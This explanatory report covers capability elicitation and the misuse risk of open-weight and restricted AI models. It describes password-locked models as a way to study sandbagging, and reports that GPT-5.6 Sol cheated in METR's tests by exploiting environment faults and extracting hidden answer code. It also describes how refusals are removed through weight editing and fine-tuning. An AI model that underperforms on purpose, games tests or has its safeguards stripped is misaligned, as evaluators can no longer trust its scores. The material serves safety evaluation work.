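### Recovering an ability that someone has hidden

None of these experiments shows how well the model could have done with the best possible method. A team may raise a model's score by 12 points without knowing whether a better method would add another 2 or another 40. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability whose true level they know, then checking which methods recover it.

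In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own attempts and the training favoured the better ones.

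Researchers later built a stronger lock with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing. They also tried methods that need no training: putting worked examples in the prompt, writing the beginning of the model's answer, and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

| Task | Lock | What recovered the ability | What fell short |
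|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Password | A few good demonstrations, or reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning from random output |
| Mathematics | Password | A few good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning from very poor attempts |
| Explaining errors in code | Password | Reinforcement learning | Demonstrations, which left a large gap |
| General multiple-choice questions | Password | A few hundred good demonstrations | A handful of demonstrations |
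| Multiple-choice questions related to weapons | Password or circuit-breaking | Prompting, especially with several techniques combined | Activation steering |
| Writing code | Circuit-breaking | Further training on the task, or training not to refuse | Prompting and activation steering |

For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The model already had the ability, and training only had to change when the model used it. Multiple-choice questions needed more examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

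The results depended on the quality of the demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model as demonstrations, the locked model improved but often stayed far below its real ability, however many examples it saw. They noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and said their result weakened the conclusions one could draw from such tests.

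Training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective. If a model hides only its dangerous abilities, a team that trains it on harmless tasks may recover very little. The team probably needs examples from the dangerous subject itself, which are harder to get and riskier to handle.

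A tester who could only send prompts would have recovered the answers to the multiple-choice questions about weapons but missed the code-writing ability hidden by the circuit-breaking lock. Hacking tasks are more like writing code than picking an answer from a list, so failing one in a prompt-only test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

These experiments used small models with artificial locks, which may have been unusually easy to open. In a simpler setting, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models to be locked from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The experiments also tested only abilities that some prompt could bring out. They did not measure what tools or longer retraining could add, and outsiders who retrain open-weight models have gone further than these experiments did.

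#### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging matters for misuse only if the model performs better for an attacker than it did for the testers. A model that reliably fails weapons questions for everyone adds no danger until someone trains that behaviour away. The worrying cases are a model that underperforms only when it detects a test, and a model whose hidden capabilities an attacker can elicit but the testers could not.

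In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt explain how such a model might resist training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries, so if the model never makes a good attempt at a dangerous task, there is nothing to reward. Training the model to imitate good demonstrations avoids this problem, provided that people can write them.

A password-locked model also differs from a real sandbagger because it was trained on many good answers paired with the password, which may make those answers easier to bring back. A real sandbagger might also influence what it learns from the testers' training. Roger and Greenblatt still expected that a few excellent demonstrations would usually be enough for models built like today's.

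Their findings offer much less protection against a dishonest company. A developer could train its model to fail at dangerous tasks during an evaluation, and the two researchers think it could probably rig a fine-tuning test as well. An outsider who retrains the model through the developer's service has to trust that the service does what the developer claims. Testers with the weights on their own computers would need less trust, although a developer could still try to make the model hard to retrain.

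### What outside testers may do

Outside testers of an open-weight model have the same access as anyone else. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, and the developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so METR did not need their cooperation. Outsiders who want to test a closed model before its release depend on the access the developer offers.

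Developers have gradually given outside evaluators more access. In the 2024 study, METR worked mostly with released versions of GPT-4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and final release candidates. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use its most capable internal models for a study of misalignment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this access included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. These can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability, misunderstood the task or decided not to try.

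For its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) had access to the final model, its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and a guide to setting the model up in Codex. OpenAI also answered questions about its internal practices. METR's list of what it received does not include permission to retrain the model, although retraining was the most reliable method in the experiments with hidden abilities.

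This access did not produce a usable estimate of the model's time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of the task, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
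|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting a cheat as a failure or a success means guessing whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids that guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Seven months earlier, the same kind of test had still given METR a usable estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

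METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this judgment on the general trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so this part of the outside evaluation relied partly on the developer's own testing. METR also thought that the wording of prompts and tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so the measured cheating rate may depend partly on how testers elicit the model's behavior.

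Counting every cheat as a failure is the riskiest of the three rules for a misuse evaluation, because an intruder would want a model to find hidden files and exploit software faults. A developer could report such runs separately as evidence of hacking ability, however it scores the intended task.

METR did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said that the review had not changed any of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also thought that some questions, such as whether a model has learned to avoid detection, were impossible to settle without deep access to a company's internal systems.

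METR has since proposed ways for developers to work with it to produce and share evidence about their internal AI development. The proposal concerns loss of control rather than misuse. Its topics include how to analyse a company's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens.

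OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as protection against blind spots. Giving testers narrow access would weaken that protection, since a blind spot may lie in something the company didn't think to let them test.

Wider access should help testers find more of what a model can do, but none of the published experiments described here tested a frontier model at several levels of access and compared the scores. The closest substitutes are the experiments with hidden abilities, which suggest that permission to retrain the model would help most on complex tasks and little on simple questions, where good prompts already do well.

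### Protocols and safety margins

Access helps a team little if it elicits badly. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist the institute uses for elicitation. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and make sure that test answers have not leaked into the material they use to improve the model. They fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the available prompting techniques. They also report the methods that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

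The institute uses the same kind of experiment to represent different attackers. An attacker may lack the skill to build a scaffold, the expertise to judge the model's answers, or the computing power to run many copies at once. Testers can limit themselves in the same ways and measure how much the score falls. This gives them scores for different kinds of attackers, which are more informative than a single maximum. The checklist makes experiments easier to compare, but it doesn't establish when a team has done enough elicitation, which the institute describes as "part science, part craft".

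METR has published guidelines with a more definite procedure. The evaluators first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks. They then run the real test and sort its failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability. The scaffold cuts off the instructions, for example, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, which a small amount of training would probably change. Evaluators repair these failures and run the task again, or simply count it as a success.
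- A real failure has no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce such failures on the practice tasks and let the remaining ones stand in the real test.
- A tradeoff is easy to fix for one task but might cause trouble on another. A model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can either repair it during the test or address it beforehand on the practice tasks.

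The imagined developer's team corrected a spurious failure when it repaired a tool that kept crashing. Under these guidelines, the earlier score of 1 in 10 would not have been valid.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance, and that their safety margin covers what better elicitation could add. METR recommends checking both claims later. Another team could try to beat the score, and the evaluators could compare the model's eventual performance with their projection. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall neatly into these groups.

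Nobody has shown how large the margin should be. Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer in 2023, but they expressed gains in terms of training compute, which does not convert directly into points on a hacking test. The experiments on fixed models give very different figures. Suppose again that the threshold is a 60% success rate and the model scored 40%. The 8-point gain METR measured in 2024 would raise the score to 48%, and the 12 points that larger budgets added on FrontierMath would raise it to 52%. The 28 points from a change of scaffold would raise it to 68%, which is over the threshold.

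None of these figures is a good estimate for a cyber range, because they come from other tasks and the teams started from setups of different quality. A team that has tried several scaffolds and a large budget already has some of this gain, so adding the full figure to its result would count that part twice.

Testers can estimate one part of the margin from their own results, namely the part that comes from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a score is still rising at the limit. If y is the score at a given number of tokens, the slope is:

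*slope = (y(limit) − y(half the limit)) / log₁₀ 2*

The result is the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. If the imagined model scored 37% at half its budget and 40% at the full budget, the slope is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. An attacker willing to spend ten times as much might then reach 50%. The curve could flatten sooner. The estimate also covers only one way an attacker might do better, since a new scaffold could raise the whole curve.

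To set a margin for new methods, evaluators need a record of past tests. For each model, the record would include their score on a dangerous task at release and the best score anyone later obtained from it. After enough models, they could choose a margin that would have covered, say, nine out of ten of the later improvements. Developers could build such a record for closed models by retesting old versions with new techniques. The record would still be less reliable for a new model that differs a lot from the old ones, and it could not include methods that attackers keep to themselves.

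## Experiments on retraining open-weight models

People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals or train it in new skills, and its developer cannot recall their copies. A score for the released version therefore measures only the model an attacker starts with.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. It adds that these attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study directly because their developers monitor use.

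*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share this weakness. Many developers let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers had used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Restricting open models would still leave people able to fine-tune closed ones. The objection holds for refusals, but the developer of a closed model can screen the training data that customers upload and shut down their accounts, which nobody can do for downloaded weights. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

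### Removing the refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much of a model's apparent safety disappears with its refusals. Ideally they would have asked each model truly dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They estimated the result from two separate measurements:

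*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance*

Accuracy is the share of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless but test knowledge relevant to misuse. The team used the probability that the model gave to each option, so even a model inclined to refuse produced an answer. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. Another AI model wrote the 1,111 requests, and an automated judge scored the responses. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability without safeguards minus the same figure with them.

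As released, Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly and complied with practically none of the dangerous biology requests, so its score was 0.73 × 0.00 = 0. The team then edited the weights to suppress refusals, which required no training. After the edit, accuracy was 74% and compliance was 98%, for a score of 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73. Accuracy barely changed, so almost all of the increase in the score came from higher compliance.

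The team also tried a second method, training the model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Multiplying the published accuracy and compliance rates for biology gives these scores:

| Model | As released | After training on 51 examples | After editing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
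| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | no usable version |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | method failed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The two largest Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, score highest after their weights are edited, but they would seem safest to someone who tested only the released versions. Larger models know more, and in the Qwen family they also refuse more, so a test with the refusals in place hides the growth in knowledge.

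Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger, which is broadly true of Qwen but less consistent for Llama. With edited weights, the gap is 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and only 0.50 and 0.66 for the two 70-billion-parameter models, because those two already complied more often as released. The score after modification rises more steadily with size than the gap does, and it is more useful for judging what an attacker could get.

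Modifying a model can also make it less dangerous. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests from the start, so it had few refusals to remove. Training it on the 51 harmful examples lowered both its accuracy and its compliance. This training also degraded larger models. It reduced the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ordinary trivia questions from 93% to 70%, while editing the weights left it at 92%. A tester who tried only the training method would have underestimated what an attacker could get from that model.

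People can also remove safeguards by accident. In one experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B on 50 examples containing only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from about zero to 74%. A company that adapts an open model for customer service could therefore publish a version that refuses far less than the original, without intending to.

The formula gives models credit for guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing and answers everything would still score about 0.25. Llama-3.2-1B got 36% of the cyber questions right, not far above chance. Multiplying the two rates also makes sense only if a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless quiz. If it is less accurate, as the team thinks possible, the product overstates the danger. The product can also understate the danger, because the team gave the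 models no tools and taught them nothing new about weapons or hacking.

The study covers only two families of models, and their developers had not designed the safeguards to resist tampering. Later safeguards may resist it better, although the team cites work showing that two earlier tamper-resistant designs were fairly brittle.

### How often released models comply

Not every attacker will modify a model, so it still matters how often the released version helps. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports figures from Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments. In September, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written, single-message requests for help with cyber misuse. An AI judge recorded a violation when the response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

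The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. The 44% comes from one model, so it is not an estimate for open-weight models in general. Scale also has a commercial interest in showing that models fail such tests, and the judge may have misclassified some borderline responses, since attackers and defenders often need the same code.

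TechInformed reports that British and American government agencies tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive cyber operations. This finding concerns what the model would attempt, and many of its attempts failed.

Scale's compliance percentages mean different things for open and closed models. A closed model that complies with 1% of prompts will keep refusing nearly all such requests until someone finds a way around its safeguards. The 44% figure for an open model applies only when people use it unchanged. Someone who edits the weights could probably raise compliance to nearly 100%, as Dombrowski's team did with most of the models they edited.

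### Teaching a model new skills

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker access only to capabilities the model already has. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers also tried to make the model more capable of harm. According to OpenAI, the default version did not reach the company's High threshold in any of the three categories it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A developer that tested only the released version could have ended its evaluation with that result.

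In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialised data and has a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

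The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did no worse on a general science test. They then trained a biology version with a web browser, using specialist questions and exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols. They trained a cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a browser. They did not train a version for self-improvement because they judged the model far from the threshold for that capability and unlikely to reach it through further training of this kind.

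#### Biology

The training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, despite extra training on that skill.

The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The team used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards. The retrained gpt-oss beat that version by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a separate group of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity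 nonprofit, the two models scored about the same on average.

Among open-weight models, the retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often not by much:

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against existing open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from the other three |
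| Troubleshooting experiments with unpublished protocols | Clearly ahead |
| SecureBio's tests, on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capability already available. Their comparison probably overstated the increase, because they did not retrain the rival models. An attacker could retrain those too, and might then get as much from them as from gpt-oss.

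#### Cybersecurity

Retraining barely helped in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. Without hints, all the models failed every task on five cyber ranges.

The original model had never refused on these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The model did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. The team also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points.

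Repeated attempts were the exception. The team estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges if given 367 attempts at each, though an attacker who tried that often on a live system would probably attract attention.

These results fit the earlier prediction that retraining adds little when a model is too weak to use what it learns. They are therefore a poor guide to newer open-weight models, which handle long tasks much better. A model that can already manage its time and tools may gain more from practice on hacking.

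#### Why the true maximum may be higher

The team gives several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Its training data was small and patchy. The cyber set, for example, had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were simple, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. The team adds that using specialised software or combining gpt-oss with other models could also improve performance.

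Further training on raw documents might also add knowledge that reinforcement learning could not. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut, and saw no sign that the cut had lowered gpt-oss's biology scores. This is some evidence that restoring the biology data would not help much. But halving a dataset is a mild intervention, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the documents that OpenAI removed completely.

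The study also had limited outside scrutiny. The retraining was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. One of them, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. The review was still useful in other ways, but a reviewer is less likely than a second team doing its own retraining to discover that a completely different method works better.

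Better closed models also give attackers better options. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on the outputs of a safeguarded closed model can make the open model more capable at harmful tasks.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on a judgement about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what attackers can already do with existing tools. Absolute risk, by contrast, is all the risk from what the model can do, including what other tools can do too. OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do little to limit misuse once the weights were public.

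The argument for using marginal risk, as the European code's exemption does, is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded.

Small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose the best open model completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks and the threshold for serious concern is 60%. A developer releases a model that completes 33% and truthfully reports a small marginal risk. The next developer uses 33% as the baseline and releases a model that completes 36%. After ten such releases, an open model reaches the threshold, though no developer has reported an increase of more than three points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

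Marginal risk also depends on which existing tools are included in the baseline. If the baseline includes closed models, the developer has to decide how much help an attacker can get from them. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the access of an attacker who had completely defeated o3's safeguards. If those safeguards are hard to defeat, the baseline is too high and an open release looks less harmful than it is.

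A score also may not reflect why attackers would prefer one model to another. Two models may do equally well on a test while one is cheaper to run or easier to retrain. Releasing the cheaper one would give more people access to the same ability without raising the best available score.

### Removing the training data

If safeguards are easy to remove, a developer can try to leave the dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage.

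*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it had two versions of the model write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, with the software's defences turned on and three attempts at each task. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

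Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the same test and that V4.1-Flash, an open model from DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. A larger test could produce them too, but if there were 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

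Even if the drop is real, an attacker might cancel it by trying more often. Suppose every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent. If the released model solves 81% of tasks within three attempts, its success rate p on a single attempt is:

*p = 1 − (1 − 0.81)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43*

It would then solve about 94% with five attempts, more than the version with the security data solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this. But the calculation shows that a drop of 9.5 points is small compared with what more attempts might add.

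Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model with existing ones. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the company aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is an argument about marginal risk that includes closed models in the baseline. Maier reports that Moonshot places K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. He points out that outsiders cannot check this comparison because it relies on the company's own test. However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) also puts K3.1 Pro level with a closed model from June on three cyber ranges.

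Moonshot's figures suggest that releasing K3.1 Pro added little risk relative to existing open models, because it scored below DeepSeek's open model on this test. The absolute risk looks greater, because anyone can now download a model that writes working exploits for about four in five of the flaws it was tested on, up from one in three for Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot argues that open access also helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. That is a real benefit, but whether it outweighs the harm can't be determined from a capability score.

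#### Whether retraining would restore the ability

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November. Outsiders can now try to restore what the company left out, but no public result yet shows whether they can.

Retraining would probably succeed at least partly. The released model kept its general coding skills, and a version of the same underlying model trained with security data reached 90.5%. Capture-the-flag challenges are also publicly available for training. But a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive to retrain, which would exclude many of the less capable attackers.

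The password-locked models had already learned the hidden ability, so the experiments with them do not settle the question. Removing data should prevent a model from learning some things, so an attacker would have to teach the model those things, which takes more data and computing power. How much more depends on what K3.1 Pro had already learned from K3 and from its ordinary coding work.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a method that developers could use to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model once an evaluation had flagged it. The method had to withstand later retraining and editing of the weights, and leave legitimate skills intact. The researchers tested methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, recalling facts and executing code, and none met all the requirements. They note that an attacker with enough computing power can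 always train a model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make recovering the ability as expensive as possible.

By that standard, the important measure for K3.1 Pro is how much data and computing power it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%. Moonshot could find out by retraining the released version on security tasks.

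## Comparisons of restricted models with open-weight models given tools

Developers sometimes respond to a dangerous test result with a restricted release, which means offering the model only to approved users. As with marginal risk, the benefit depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Let R be the best result attackers could get from the restricted model, and B the best result they can get from any model they can actually obtain. Withholding the restricted model then lowers what they can achieve by

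*R − B, or by nothing if B is at least as large as R*

A capability evaluation of the restricted model estimates R but provides no information about B, which can rise whenever anyone releases another model or a better scaffold. Even a sound evaluation can therefore mislead people about later misuse if they look at only one model.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use the model to find and repair flaws in critical software. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post for the security company AISLE, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic also reported that, without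 human help, the model had found a 17-year-old flaw in the related system FreeBSD and written a working attack that used it.

Government tests also pointed to a high R. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That result was out of date within a month. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that a newer version with the same product name succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

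OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same spring as Claude Mythos Preview. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, though it never completed Cooling Tower. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and described the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

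The sceptics' observation has at least two possible explanations. Mythos Preview may have added less danger than Anthropic feared, or GPT-5.5's safeguards may have kept most attackers from using the model's capabilities. The benchmark scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because AISI normally tests closed models with their cyber safeguards switched off. For an attacker who must get past the safeguards, B may be much lower than GPT-5.5's score.

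Restricted release also depends on keeping unapproved users out. Someone who took over an approved user's account would have the restricted model, so B would equal R. Governments can also tighten the list of approved users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

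OpenAI has taken a similar approach with looser versions of its public models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, many of whom had been getting frequent refusals from frontier models. The restriction applies to the looser version, so an attacker who gets past the public model's safeguards may gain much of the same ability.

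### What AISLE and Semgrep tested

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE argued that much of Mythos Preview's ability was already widely available. It isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had described and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

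The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, but it labelled the OpenBSD code robust. AISLE also gave more than 25 models a piece of harmless code that looks vulnerable. Several small open models correctly classified it as safe, while many larger closed ones did not. Fort concludes from these changes in ranking that no single model is best at cybersecurity.

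The eight-out-of-eight result on the FreeBSD flaw is weaker evidence than it appears, because AISLE had already isolated the code and explained where its input came from. A real search may begin with hundreds of thousands of files. Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search. That may be right, but the experiment did not include one.

The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader pointed out the problem, AISLE gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the repaired one, three times each. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

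False alarms matter because most code is sound. If one function in a 1,000-function program is flawed, a model that always notices the flaw but also reports two thirds of the sound functions would flag about 667 functions, only one of them flawed. The false alarm rate may be lower on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which closely resemble flawed ones. An attacker could also discard false alarms by trying an attack on each flagged function, but this requires a model that can turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit.

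AISLE asked the models it tested how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible plans, but nobody tested those plans. None of the models came up with the step Fort considers most creative in Mythos Preview's attack. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

Semgrep, another security company, made the detection task harder. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes an experiment on the same two flaws with three leading closed models and two that the company classed as open source. Each model made eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the flawed function. The prompt asked for the vulnerability without describing it. The table counts the runs out of eight in which the model's main finding was in the right function:

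| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, one function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | unclear | 0 | 8, one of which called the code safe |

The figure for DeepSeek R1 on the FreeBSD function is unclear because Semgrep's text and appendix don't match. Finding the right function is also a lenient criterion when the model is given only one function. No model fully described either flaw in any of the 80 whole-file runs, and full descriptions were still rare when models were given only the function.

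Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts came close to describing how each flaw worked, and that a known flaw is much easier to find than a new one. But Semgrep's own test probably underestimated the models, because simply asking a model to find the flaw in a file is weak elicitation. Mythos Preview worked in a scaffold that let it form a guess, run the program and check the result. Neither company gave the other models that scaffold, so neither experiment shows how close they would have come to Mythos Preview under the same conditions.

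AISLE and Semgrep both sell security products, and each company's conclusion suits its business. AISLE sells a system that works with many models, and it concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep found that models did better when conventional software first picked out the suspicious code, a result it called "not unwelcome". Both published enough detail for others to check their work, and their results are compatible. Many models can recognise these flaws once someone has narrowed the search, but few can without that help.

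### Whether the system matters more than the model

To test Fort's claim properly, researchers would need to compare different systems built around the same model, and different models within the same system. The available results cover parts of each comparison.

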